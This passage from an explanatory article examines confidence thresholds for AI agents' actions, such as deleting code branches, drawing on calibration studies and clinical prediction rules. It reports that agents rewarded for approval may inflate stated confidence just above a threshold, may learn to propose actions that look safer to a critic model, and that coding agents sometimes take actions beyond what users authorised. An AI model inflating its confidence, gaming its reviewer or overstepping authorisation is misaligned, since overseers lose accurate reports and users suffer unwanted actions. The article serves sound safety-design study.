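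Kumaran and colleagues used a common method, temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant using 1,000 questions kept out of the main experiment. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the best value was 4.1. In a choice between two options, that turns 99% confidence into about 75%. The corrected figures had an expected calibration error of 4.6 percentage points.

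A correction that keeps confidence figures in the same order cannot improve how well they rank successes above failures. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple correction cut the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts from 42 percentage points to 1, mostly by removing overconfidence. But the forecasts had a ranking score of only 0.58, so even after correction they barely distinguished the model's successes from its failures.

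Corrections also depend on the cases used to fit them. Moon fitted one on quiz questions from TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects. With a 75% threshold, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. A correction fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA made the models cautious, and it worked well at a 50% threshold. A correction fitted on the branches of one tidy project could likewise give false assurance on a messier one.

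The number of labelled cases also matters, though perhaps less than expected. For one model at a 75% threshold, Moon found that a correction fitted on 100 questions did slightly worse than abstaining every time. A correction fitted on 200 did slightly better than abstaining, and using 2,540 improved the result only a little more. The uncorrected confidence figure did far worse than any of these corrections. However, the model often got these quiz questions wrong, and rare errors need many more labelled cases.

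### Right on average and wrong on the dangerous cases

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 branch deletions and reports 98% confidence in each. Most of the branches are merged, meaning their work is already in the main version of the project.

| Branches | Number | Dangerous to delete | Agent's confidence | Share that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 960 | 4 | 98% | 99.6% |
| Unmerged | 40 | 16 | 98% | 60% |
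| All | 1,000 | 20 | 98% | 98% |

The agent's expected calibration error is zero, but its confidence is badly wrong for unmerged branches, which account for 16 of the 20 dangerous deletions. Recalibrating on all 1,000 cases would change nothing, because the agent's confidence is already right on average.

As before, a dangerous deletion loses 360 minutes and a question to a perfect reviewer takes 2. With a 95% threshold, the agent deletes everything and loses 7,200 minutes. With a 99.4% threshold, it asks about everything, which takes 2,000 minutes. An agent that reported the true figure for each group would ask about only the 40 unmerged branches. It would spend 80 minutes on questions and lose 1,440 to the four dangerous merged branches, for a total of 1,520.

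The remedy is to check calibration separately for each kind of action, especially where mistakes are likely or serious. This requires someone to identify the right kinds and find enough cases of each. Forty unmerged branches could reveal a gap between 98% confidence and 60% accuracy, but not between 98% confidence and 95% accuracy.

Real agents are also more likely to be overconfident about tasks they fail than underconfident about tasks they complete. Across the models and methods that Kaddour and colleagues tested, 62% of forecasts for failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success, while only 11% of forecasts for successful tasks gave less than a 30% chance.

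### Whether models act on their confidence

A developer can compare the confidence figure with the threshold in code, or write the threshold in the prompt and leave the comparison to the model. A prompt rule such as "delete only if you are more than 95% sure" works only if the model uses its confidence when it decides whether to act.

In a four-phase experiment, Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that models do. In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded its token probabilities and corrected them as described above.

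In the second phase, the researchers let GPT-4o abstain and warned it that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first phase predicted these abstentions, with an effect about ten times as large as the effect of question difficulty, wording or how easily related information could be retrieved. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. This implicit threshold was soft, as 10 extra percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by only about 12 points.

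GPT-4o did not use its confidence very well when selecting which questions to answer. It skipped more than half of them, which raised its accuracy only slightly, to 69.1%. Its corrected token probabilities had a ranking score of 0.90, so a program that answered only the questions with the highest probabilities would have done better.

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects abstention in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal activity researchers can inspect and alter. They averaged that activity separately over 25 questions where the model was confident and 25 where it was not, and took the difference. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without any push, 66.5% when pushed hardest towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence.

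They attribute about 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision. This split calls for some caution because they defined confident questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining. The push may therefore have changed the model's inclination to answer as well as its confidence in the answer.

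In the fourth phase, models were prompted to estimate their confidence silently, answer if it exceeded a stated threshold, and otherwise abstain by picking the option to seek advice. The threshold ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but did not follow it closely. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated threshold was only about 46%. If the same fitted line holds at higher values, a 95% threshold would make GPT-4o abstain more often than not even when it was certain.

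This behaviour depended on the prompt's wording. The prompt that worked on GPT-4o failed on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% of the time above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80%, and the researchers used the one that produced a rate of 100%. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it had abstained only 4% of the time in the second phase. So the experiment is good evidence that models can use their confidence to abstain, but weaker evidence that a given model will do so when a developer writes a threshold into a prompt.

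Wang and colleagues got less encouraging results with RiskEval, a test in which the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. They raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points, which raises the best confidence threshold for answering from about 9% to 99%. The models' abstention rates and stated confidence barely changed. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

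The researchers then decided whether to count each answer by comparing the model's stated confidence with the correct threshold, instead of leaving the decision to the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to −0.004, on a scale where abstaining every time scores 0. All ten still scored below 0. An external threshold ensures that a model's stated confidence determines whether its answer counts, but it cannot make up for confidence that is far too high.

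### Why the two results can both hold

The two studies used different models, although both included members of the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families. Kumaran and colleagues told the models what threshold to use and how to apply it, while Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. Kumaran's study also listed abstaining as one of the numbered options, while Wang's used some very hard exam questions.

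Moon's experiment helps separate these explanations. Adding a line that told small models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, a higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. Stating the rule as a penalty instead of a threshold raised abstention only from 20% to 24%. The way a prompt offers abstention may therefore explain much of the difference in how often models abstain, but not why GPT-4o responded to the threshold and Moon's models did not.

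Tests on larger models are reasonably consistent with this. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Raising the penalty for a wrong choice from 0.5 to 2 points had almost no effect. Explicitly telling models to abstain if no option was valid did help, cutting GPT-5-mini's rate of invalid choices from 23.5% to 12.8% on questions it had reliably solved in their original form. Berman and Deng (2026), in *Good Memory Has ECC*, found that raising the penalty for errors also had little effect on how often models answered questions about long texts and videos.

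Kalai and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that they abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, the models still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by always abstaining. Stating a threshold may therefore not make a model cautious enough.

Training a model to follow thresholds may not solve this. Moon trained a small model with thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. The model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient 30%. At 75% it answered about 1%, but more than 93% when Moon also asked it to keep replies to a few words. Training on four thresholds instead of two produced a more sensible pattern, but the request for brevity still disrupted that pattern.

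Evidence on the newest models is sparse. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) covers eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for Fable 5.1 and Astra, at about 11 points each. The study tested whether models detect a missing answer, not whether they follow a threshold, but its results suggest that an abstention rate reflects a model's general tendency to abstain more than its uncertainty.

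An agent's threshold rule is safer when code compares the threshold with a confidence figure that the developer has recalibrated on similar cases.

### Confidence over a whole task

A question needs one answer, but an agent may take 100 actions to finish a task. If each is 99% likely to be safe, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 are safe is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

For the whole task to have a 95% chance of being safe, each action would have to be about 99.95% likely to be safe. If each action only just cleared a 95% threshold, the whole task would have about a 0.6% chance of being safe.

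Mistakes are seldom independent. An agent that has misunderstood which branches the user meant may get every deletion wrong for the same reason. If a task has 100 actions, each with a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that the task contains a mistake can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if the actions are always all safe or all dangerous together, and 100% if no two mistakes ever happen in the same task, because their chances then add up.

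The risk of a mistake over the whole task matters less when losses are separate and add up. With 100 deletions at 99% confidence and a loss of 360 minutes per mistake, the expected loss is 360 minutes, whether or not the mistakes are related. A threshold set for each deletion from the loss per mistake therefore remains correct. The risk over the whole task matters when one mistake is enough to ruin everything, as when an agent sends a confidential file to an outsider.

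### Several uncertain checks on one action

The same problem can arise within a single action, if its safety depends on several things that software can only estimate. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe an agent that is about to send text based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier puts the chance that the messages refer to a confidential matter at 45% for one and 25% for the other. If the software applies a 50% threshold to each message, both pass and the agent sends the text. But the question is whether either message is confidential. If the two chances are independent, the answer is

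1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 59%

If they are not, it could be from 45% to 70%. Checking each message separately discards the information needed to see that the combined risk is high.

Assuming independence can also understate the risk. In another of their examples, one file has a 90% chance of being sensitive, and a redaction tool has a 10% chance of failing to clean it. The agent combines the result with a second file that has a 20% chance of being sensitive. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is 27.2%. In the worst case, the tool fails only when the first file is sensitive and never when the second one is, so the chance is 10% + 20% = 30%. A rule that blocks anything at 30% or above would stop the action only in the worst case.

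Repeating a check can make the error in a confidence figure much larger if the figure assumes that the runs fail independently. If a redaction tool fails 10% of the time, running it twice on the same file would reduce the risk to 1% under that assumption. But a tool that misses a phone number once may miss it every time, which leaves the risk at 10%.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose calculating the highest risk consistent with the individual probabilities and comparing it with a single threshold. The exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of uncertain facts grows, so they use an approximation that tracks facts in pairs. They prove that the approximation never falls below the true worst case, but it may block harmless actions. It could block many of them over long tasks, because 100 separate risks of 1% have a worst case of 100% unless the developer can say something about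 how they are related. The method lets the developer declare that two failures are independent or tend to occur together.

The guarantee also depends on the input probabilities. The researchers suggest measuring how often each tool fails on labelled cases and using a cautious upper estimate of that rate. They assume that attackers cannot make the tools fail more often, which may not be true of a classifier that reads text from strangers.

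### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether agents can predict success on a whole task. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems that require changes to several files, and three models (GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5). For each task, one agent did the work, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt.

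Reviewers that saw the finished code greatly overestimated the chance of success. GPT's reviewer predicted a 73% chance on average, but only 35% of the tasks succeeded. Gemini's predicted 77% when 22% succeeded, and Claude's predicted 61% when 27% succeeded. Their ranking scores, from 0.51 to 0.58, were close to chance.

Forecasts made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better than reviews of the code did for all three models, with scores from 0.53 to 0.64, although the forecaster had less information. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures a reviewer who would otherwise think about how hard the task is. In one example, a forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need an exact setting name that it could not look up. After seeing the code, the reviewer raised this to 82%, but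 the code failed.

Drops in confidence during the work were no more informative. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of tasks and GPT's in 71%, but it fell by about as much in tasks that succeeded as in tasks that failed. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have interrupted successful and failing work about equally.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error somewhat, from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude, but slightly more than doubled the cost per task. GPT's reviewers lowered their forecasts for working and failing code alike, which a developer could do more cheaply by recalibrating. Claude's and Gemini's reviewers lowered their forecasts more for code that failed than for code that worked, but again the sample was too small to be sure. One reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a new field would never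 appear in the program's output and gave the code a 25% chance of working, where an ordinary reviewer had given it 85%.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also finds that agents are overconfident. When they predicted their own scores on long, specialised tasks, they overestimated them on average, though the error shrank when they had more information about the task.

An agent may find it easier to judge whether one deletion is safe than to forecast whether it will succeed at a whole programming task. It can check whether a branch is merged, but often cannot run the hidden tests that will decide whether its code works. Also, nothing in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues depended on the forecasts, whereas a threshold rule lets the agent go ahead when its confidence figure is high.

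## Agents that gain by reporting high confidence

If reporting high confidence lets an agent act, and training rewards the agent for acting, training may raise the reported confidence without making the actions safer. The simplest case to start from is one where the reported confidence affects only a score for accuracy.

### Scores that favour honest reports

Suppose an agent reports a confidence r that a deletion is safe, and someone later finds out whether it was. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, charges the agent the squared gap between the report and the outcome, counting a safe deletion as 1 and a dangerous one as 0. If the deletion is safe with probability p, the expected penalty is

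p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, so the penalty is smallest when r = p. For a deletion that is 70% likely to be safe, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if the honest report scores better on average than every other report.

Some scores that look sensible lack this property. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, the average penalty would be 0.42 for the honest report of 70% but only 0.30 for a report of 100%.

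### Adding a reward for acting

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, add a reward that the agent earns only if its report reaches the threshold, τ. Leaving out the constant term, the agent's expected score is

−w_C(r − p)² + w_A·R if r ≥ τ

−w_C(r − p)² if r < τ

Here w_C is the weight on accuracy, w_A is the weight on acting, and R is the reward for the task.

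If p is below τ, an honest report costs nothing but gets the action blocked. Reporting exactly τ costs w_C(τ − p)² and earns w_A·R. A report between the two costs something and earns nothing, and a report above τ costs more for the same reward. So the agent gains by reporting τ when

(τ − p)² < w_A·R / w_C

If the ratio on the right is 0.04, the agent gains whenever p is within 0.2 of the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, every action that is more than 70% likely to be safe passes. Even with a threshold of 100%, every action that is more than 80% likely to be safe passes.

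A developer who knows the ratio can sometimes compensate by raising the threshold. To admit only actions that are at least 75% likely to be safe, the developer would set it at 95%. Lovén and colleagues prove that this correction is exact if every action carries the same reward and the adjusted threshold does not exceed 100%. Because of the 100% limit, high standards require very small ratios. A true standard of 95% needs a ratio of at most 0.05², or 0.0025. For the 99.4% standard calculated earlier for branches, accuracy would have to count more than 27,000 times as much as acting.

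The software could instead approve actions at random, with a chance that rises smoothly with the reported confidence. The best report is then approximately

r = p + (w_A·R / 2w_C) × (slope of the approval chance at p)

If the chance of approval equals the reported confidence, the slope is 1. With R also equal to 1, the inflation is w_A/(2w_C), or two percentage points when w_A/w_C is 0.04. This is much less than the 20 points possible with a sharp threshold, but a deletion with a 20% chance of being safe would now go through 22% of the time. Lovén and colleagues prove that no approval chance that rises linearly with reported confidence can match a sharp threshold, as long as the developer can compensate for inflation. Developers therefore have good reason to choose a sharp threshold, even though it gives agents with confidence near it a reason to inflate.

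### The three-way impossibility

The "trilemma" of the title is that an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, report the true probability of success for each action, and have every action approved. The proof assumes that the reports are scored with a strictly proper scoring rule and that the most useful action sometimes has a true probability of success below the threshold. It also assumes that the agent knows this probability and the developer does not.

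Given these assumptions, the proof is short. If the most useful action is 70% likely to succeed and the threshold is 90%, an honest report of 70% will block it. With a sharp threshold, the agent can achieve any two of the three aims. It can report honestly and accept the block, inflate its report, or choose a safer action if one exists, such as archiving a branch instead of deleting it.

The impossibility is less worrying than the inflation formula. A developer who installs a threshold rule wants it to stop some actions, and so has already accepted that not every action will be approved. The problem arises if training still rewards approval.

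The result also requires the agent to report its confidence in each action honestly, which is stricter than ordinary calibration. An agent that reported its average success rate for every action would be calibrated, but if that average were 92%, every action would pass a 90% threshold.

### The 540-configuration experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested the formula's predictions on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, using 40 arithmetic tasks, 30 factual questions and 30 programming tasks. They calculated confidence from the model's token probabilities. An earlier attempt with stated confidence had failed because the model gave 100% confidence for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest.

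The model wrote up to 32 answers to each task. A program then selected the answer with the highest combined score for accuracy and for clearing the threshold. The 540 configurations were every combination of six answer counts, six weights on clearing the threshold, three thresholds and five random seeds.

When agents earned nothing for clearing the threshold, selecting the best of 32 answers halved the average Brier penalty compared with a single answer. When clearing the threshold counted four times as much as accuracy, the penalty was 41% higher than with no such reward. Inflation of reported confidence grew with the reward and levelled off once the two weights were equal. The formula predicts this, since an agent gains nothing by reporting confidence further above the threshold.

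The reported confidences also clustered just above the threshold. With the threshold at 70%, the model's true success rate was below the threshold on 72 of the 100 tasks. On those tasks, 65.8% of the selected answers had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 18.6% when there was only one answer. Selecting answers at random gave 19.2%, so the scoring caused the clustering, not the larger number of answers.

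One of the five confirmed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. Inflation was 59 times as large on the tasks below the 70% threshold as on the others, but a large difference remained when the program selected at random. Much of the difference therefore reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard tasks.

All five predictions also held for Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, although inflation grew less sharply with the reward. The researchers had revised two of the five tests after first settling on them, and they archived both versions.

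The main limitation is that no model learned anything. The selection program maximised the formula directly, using the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that the formula's predictions appear in real model outputs under this kind of selection, but not that training would produce them. The rewards were also large, with ratios from 0.25 to 4. The distribution of reports also depended on the selection method. When the researchers made the program favour higher confidence among answers that cleared the threshold, the bunching at the two lower thresholds disappeared and reports moved towards the top of the scale. The researchers leave open whether larger models, or models trained with such a reward, would behave the same way.

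### Training and run time

The formula can apply even if an agent never works out the true probability and decides to lie. If reports that happen to clear the threshold earn more reward, training will tend to make them more common.

How readily an agent learns to overstate its confidence depends on the training method. With a sharp threshold, raising a report slightly lowers the agent's expected score and brings no reward until the report reaches the threshold, so training that moves in small steps may leave an honest agent honest. If the reports vary at random, some will reach the threshold by chance and be rewarded. Lovén and colleagues prove that for Brier scoring and bell-shaped variation, this pushes the average report above the honest one.

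Adding "delete only if you are more than 95% sure" to the prompt of a finished model does not change any training reward. The model may still inflate its confidence, because it learned to in training or because a high figure helps it finish the task, but the formula does not predict this. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence barely changed with the penalty for errors, which is some evidence that models do not adjust their figures to suit a rule. However, the models in that test did not need a high figure to be allowed to answer.

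The difference matters when a developer changes the threshold. A model that learned to report 90% in training might fall short of a new threshold of 95%, at least until its next round of training, while a model that adjusts its report to the threshold would clear both. To tell which kind a model is, the developer could give it the same proposed deletions with different thresholds in the prompt and see whether its reported confidence changes.

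### The cost of detecting inflation

A developer can look for inflation by comparing reports with outcomes, but this can take many cases. If the developer will accept an error probability e for both false alarms and missed inflation, a sufficient number of cases is

2 ln(1/e) / Δ²

where Δ is the size of the inflation. With e at 5%, this comes to about 150 cases for an inflation of 20 percentage points, 600 for 10 points and 2,400 for 5 points. Someone has to establish the true outcome of each.

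Fewer cases are needed when reports are close to 100%, because a single failure disproves a report of 100%. If an agent reports 100% for actions that are 80% likely to be safe, checking 14 cases gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The developer should look first at reports just above the threshold, since mixing them with honest reports of 99% would hide the inflation. A cluster of reports there is a warning sign that the developer can spot without outcome data.

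Recalibration only partly corrects for inflated confidence. If an agent reports 90% confidence that each of two deletions is safe, when one is 70% likely to be safe and the other 89%, recalibration cannot distinguish between them.

### Commitment and separate roles

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which accept that the rule will block some actions. In the first, commitment, the developer fixes in advance which actions the agent may take alone, and the agent hands the rest to a competent person or model. The proof that this preserves honesty and usefulness assumes that something forces the agent to report honestly, which is what is in doubt. It also assumes that whoever takes over does the task as well as possible, which is not true of a reviewer who approves nearly everything. The list of permitted actions is still useful because it does not depend on the agent's confidence.

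A more promising approach is to have one model act and a second model, the critic, report the confidence figure. The critic is trained only for accuracy, so its reward does not depend on whether the action goes ahead, and no extra mechanism is needed to make it report confidence honestly.

This proof assumes that the critic knows as much about the action as the agent does. A critic with less information can let dangerous actions through while scoring well on calibration. If its estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points, its average Brier penalty rises by only about 0.01, but a 10-point overestimate is enough to put an action that is 85% likely to be safe above a 90% threshold.

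Using a separate critic removes the incentive to inflate confidence, but the critic can still be overconfident for other reasons. If training still rewards the acting agent for approvals, the agent may learn to propose actions that look safer to the critic than they are. This should be harder if the critic does not read the agent's explanations.

### Earlier theorems on reports that drive decisions

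*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies a similar problem with human experts. In its example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the chance of rain exceeds a threshold. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so gains by exaggerating the chance of rain. Boutilier proves that the mayor can restore honesty by using a proper scoring rule and deducting from the forecaster's pay whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. Keeping the threshold secret reduces the temptation to exaggerate but does not remove it. The mayor may not know what the forecaster stands to gain, but a developer who trains an agent sets its reward for acting and can leave that reward out when scoring its confidence. Separating the role of estimating confidence from that of acting has the same effect.

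Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that an expert can gain by misreporting even with no interest in the decision, because nobody sees what the rejected options would have led to. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company pays experts for improving on its current forecast, which puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. One expert agrees about wind but thinks that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast has not improved. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

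Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a market of such experts can guarantee honest forecasts only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The company must also divide each score by the probability it had of choosing that option. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question only if any question might be graded and the questions less likely to be graded count for more. An agent using this remedy would sometimes have to delete branches it had rated as dangerous.

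Later work offers ways to avoid random choices. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that scoring two or more predictors against each other can lead to the best action. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast something that can be observed whatever the decision. For a branch, that might be whether its author says they still need it. Such a proxy would fill a gap in the formula used by Lovén and colleagues, which assumes someone can score the report even when the rule blocks the action.

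Scoring an expert on accuracy can also distort which action the expert recommends. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. Under the Brier score, the expert does better by recommending an action that is certain to turn out badly than a better one whose outcome is hard to predict. They prove that a score that rewards recommending the best action can strictly reward honest reports of that action's expected value, but of nothing else about its outcome. Such scores work like shares in the project, so the expert gains and loses along with the person taking the advice.

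This suggests a third remedy for agents. In the formula that Lovén and colleagues use, the reward for acting stays the same if the action turns out to be dangerous. Suppose that training instead pays B for a safe action and charges H for a dangerous one. Being allowed to act is then worth

pB − (1 − p)H

which is negative when p is below H / (H + B), the same formula as the treatment threshold. If the developer sets τ at that value, an agent below the threshold loses by inflating its report, and honesty is again the best policy.

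The charge has to match the threshold, so at a threshold of 95%, H must be 19 times B. If H is only 4 times B, acting becomes worthwhile for the agent at 80% confidence, and it may still gain by inflating its reports when its confidence is between 80% and 95%. This remedy follows from the cost formula, but the 540-configuration experiment did not test it, because the experiment gave the same reward for clearing the threshold whether the answer was right or wrong.

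### Where the comparison with medicine weakens

The Ottawa rules don't affect whether an ankle is broken, but patients and doctors can change what they report in response to the rules. A patient who wants an X-ray can exaggerate the pain or refuse to put weight on the foot, and a doctor who wants to order one can record tenderness that is barely there. People can therefore game medical rules too, though age and X-ray findings are much harder to influence than a patient's account of pain.

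An agent's confidence figure is more like the patient's account, and training can change it in every copy of the agent at once. So cases recorded before an agent trains under a threshold may be a poor guide to what its confidence means afterwards.

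## Collecting and labelling the cases a rule is derived from

Careless collection of cases usually makes a rule look better than it is. Because training can change what an agent's confidence means, the cases used to derive a threshold should come from the same version of the agent that will use it. Medical researchers have further requirements for the patients they derive a rule from, and most of these apply to agents with little change.

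### Which actions to record

Cowley and colleagues advise researchers to follow a group of patients who represent those the rule will serve, and to decide what to record before the patients arrive. For the branch rule, a developer might record every deletion the agent proposes over three months, across several teams. The record should include deletions the user refused and those nobody questioned.

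Because dangerous deletions are rare, the developer could take a shortcut by collecting 50 known disasters from incident reports, adding 50 plainly harmless deletions, and testing the rule on those. Medical researchers call this a case-control design. In *Evaluation of the Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Risk Prediction Tool*, for example, the patients with acute aortic syndrome, a group of emergencies in the body's main artery, came from three emergency departments, while the comparison patients came from only one. The people who read the charts also knew which patients had the disease.

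A set built this way cannot show how often permitted actions are dangerous, because the developer chose the proportion of dangerous cases in it. The rule in the earlier example stops 90% of dangerous deletions and 20% of acceptable ones, and about 0.7% of the deletions it permits are dangerous. In a set of 50 disasters and 50 harmless deletions, the same rule would permit 5 dangerous deletions and 40 acceptable ones, so 11% of the deletions it permits would be dangerous. The set also leaves out the doubtful cases that a rule is most likely to get wrong, such as a branch with two small unfinished changes by someone who has since moved to another team.

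Ban, Emparanza and colleagues (2016), in *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation*, estimated how much such flaws matter. They took 287 validation studies of medical rules from 31 meta-analyses and, within each meta-analysis, compared studies that had a given flaw with studies that did not. They measured performance by the diagnostic odds ratio. For an agent, this is the odds that the rule stops a dangerous action divided by the odds that it stops an acceptable one. For the earlier table of 1,000 deletions, it is

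(45 / 5) / (190 / 760) = 36

Case-control studies reported odds ratios 2.2 times as large as other studies did (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). Odds ratios were 2.0 times as large where researchers had checked some patients against a different reference standard, and 1.9 times as large in studies with fewer than 100 patients who had the outcome or fewer than 100 who did not. Multiplying the branch rule's odds ratio of 36 by 2.2 gives 79. If the false-block rate stayed at 20%, the rule would then appear to stop 95% of dangerous deletions instead of 90%, which halves its apparent miss rate.

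These multipliers are rough. When two other researchers reclassified 78 of the studies, their agreement with the original classification was low for case-control design (kappa 0.05) and for different reference standards (kappa 0.00). The result for small samples is more trustworthy because agreement was higher (kappa 0.64). Ban and colleagues found no sign that skipping some eligible patients inflated the results, so gaps in a record may matter less than choosing cases by their outcome.

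Another shortcut for developers of agents is to write the test cases themselves, but the results then depend on the wording. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests and counted actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Claude Code's rate of such actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when otherwise matching scenarios left out the statement of what the user had consented to. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the agent oversteps in ordinary use.

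### Deciding what counts as dangerous

The developer should define the outcome before anyone looks at the cases. Deleting a branch might count as dangerous if the branch held work that existed nowhere else and that somebody would have wanted within 90 days. *SNARE* (2026), another test of overreach in coding agents, uses a stricter and more mechanical definition. A run counts as overreach if the agent sets off any of several traps or makes an unrequested change to the files. Deleted files count as well as added files, because a check for only added files would miss an agent that removed a configuration file or a copyright notice.

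Someone must then apply the definition to each case without knowing the agent's confidence or the rule's output. A reviewer who knows that the agent was 99% sure may check less carefully. Cowley and colleagues also warn of "incorporation bias", which arises when researchers use a predictor to decide the outcome. If reviewers call a deletion dangerous because the branch was unmerged, a rule that relies on merge status will appear accurate whether or not anyone needed the branches. Asking the people who worked on each branch whether they needed it avoids this, though it takes longer.

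Some of those people will not answer. In *Systematic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, Obra, Singh and colleagues examined 690 medical decision tools and found that 177 relied on following up with patients to establish the outcome. The developers of one, the Canadian CT Head Rule, left out patients they could not reach. Leaving out cases is harmless only if they are missing by chance, which is unlikely for branches. A programmer who has left the company is hard to reach, and may also be the only person who knew that the branch mattered.

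A developer can at least calculate how much the gap could lower the rule's sensitivity. Suppose the developer couldn't reach anyone about 10 of the permitted branches in the earlier table and counted all 10 as acceptable. If all 10 were actually dangerous, the rule's sensitivity would be 45 in 60, or 75%, instead of 90%.

Two reviewers should label some of the cases independently. The percentage of cases they agree on is a poor measure of consistency when dangerous cases are rare. If each reviewer calls 50 of 1,000 deletions dangerous, and they never pick the same one, they still agree on 900 deletions, or 90%. Two people who each picked 50 at random would agree on about 90.5% on average, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is slightly below zero.

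Medical studies plan this check in advance. In *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children*, a second clinician assessed some of the children within an hour, without knowing the first clinician's findings. The researchers calculated that they would need 680 children to show that agreement on the result of one of the rules had a kappa above 0.6. Software reads a confidence figure the same way every time, so an agent's developer mainly needs to check agreement on the labels and on any predictor that requires judgement, such as whether the user's request covered a particular branch.

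### Predictors and the number of dangerous cases

A rule can use only what the agent or its software knows before the action. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* describes PROBAST+AI, a checklist for judging prediction studies, which covers whether predictors are available at the time of intended use. A rule derived from an agent's logs can easily break this requirement, because the logs also record what happened after the action. For example, a rule applied before the action cannot use a confidence figure that the agent gave after finishing the task.

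The more predictors a developer tries, the more dangerous cases the derivation set needs. Cowley and colleagues report a rule of thumb of ten outcome events for each candidate predictor, although simulation results are mixed on whether ten is enough, and one study's results suggest at least 20 when some predictors are uncommon. Suppose the candidates for the branch rule are the agent's confidence, merge status, time since the last change, number of authors and whether the user named the branch. With these five candidates, the developer would need 50 dangerous deletions under the rule of ten. Collecting them would take about 1,000 recorded proposals if 5% of proposals are dangerous, and about 10,000 if 0.5% are.

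Candidate predictors that the developer later drops still count when calculating the number of events per predictor. The Canadian Syncope Risk Score estimates the danger to patients who have fainted. According to a summary by the medical publisher NEJM, its developers followed 4,030 adults, of whom 3.6% had a serious event, and built the score from nine predictors. That is about 16 events per predictor. But *Selection of Candidate Predictors for Multivariable Logistic Regression* (Thiruganasambandamoorthy, Kwong and Wells, 2016) lists 43 initial candidates, which leaves only about three events for each.

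A permission checker made from a language model and written instructions has no list of predictors to count, but each rewording the developer tests on the same cases is in effect another candidate, and some will score well by luck.

### Scoring a threshold on the cases that chose it

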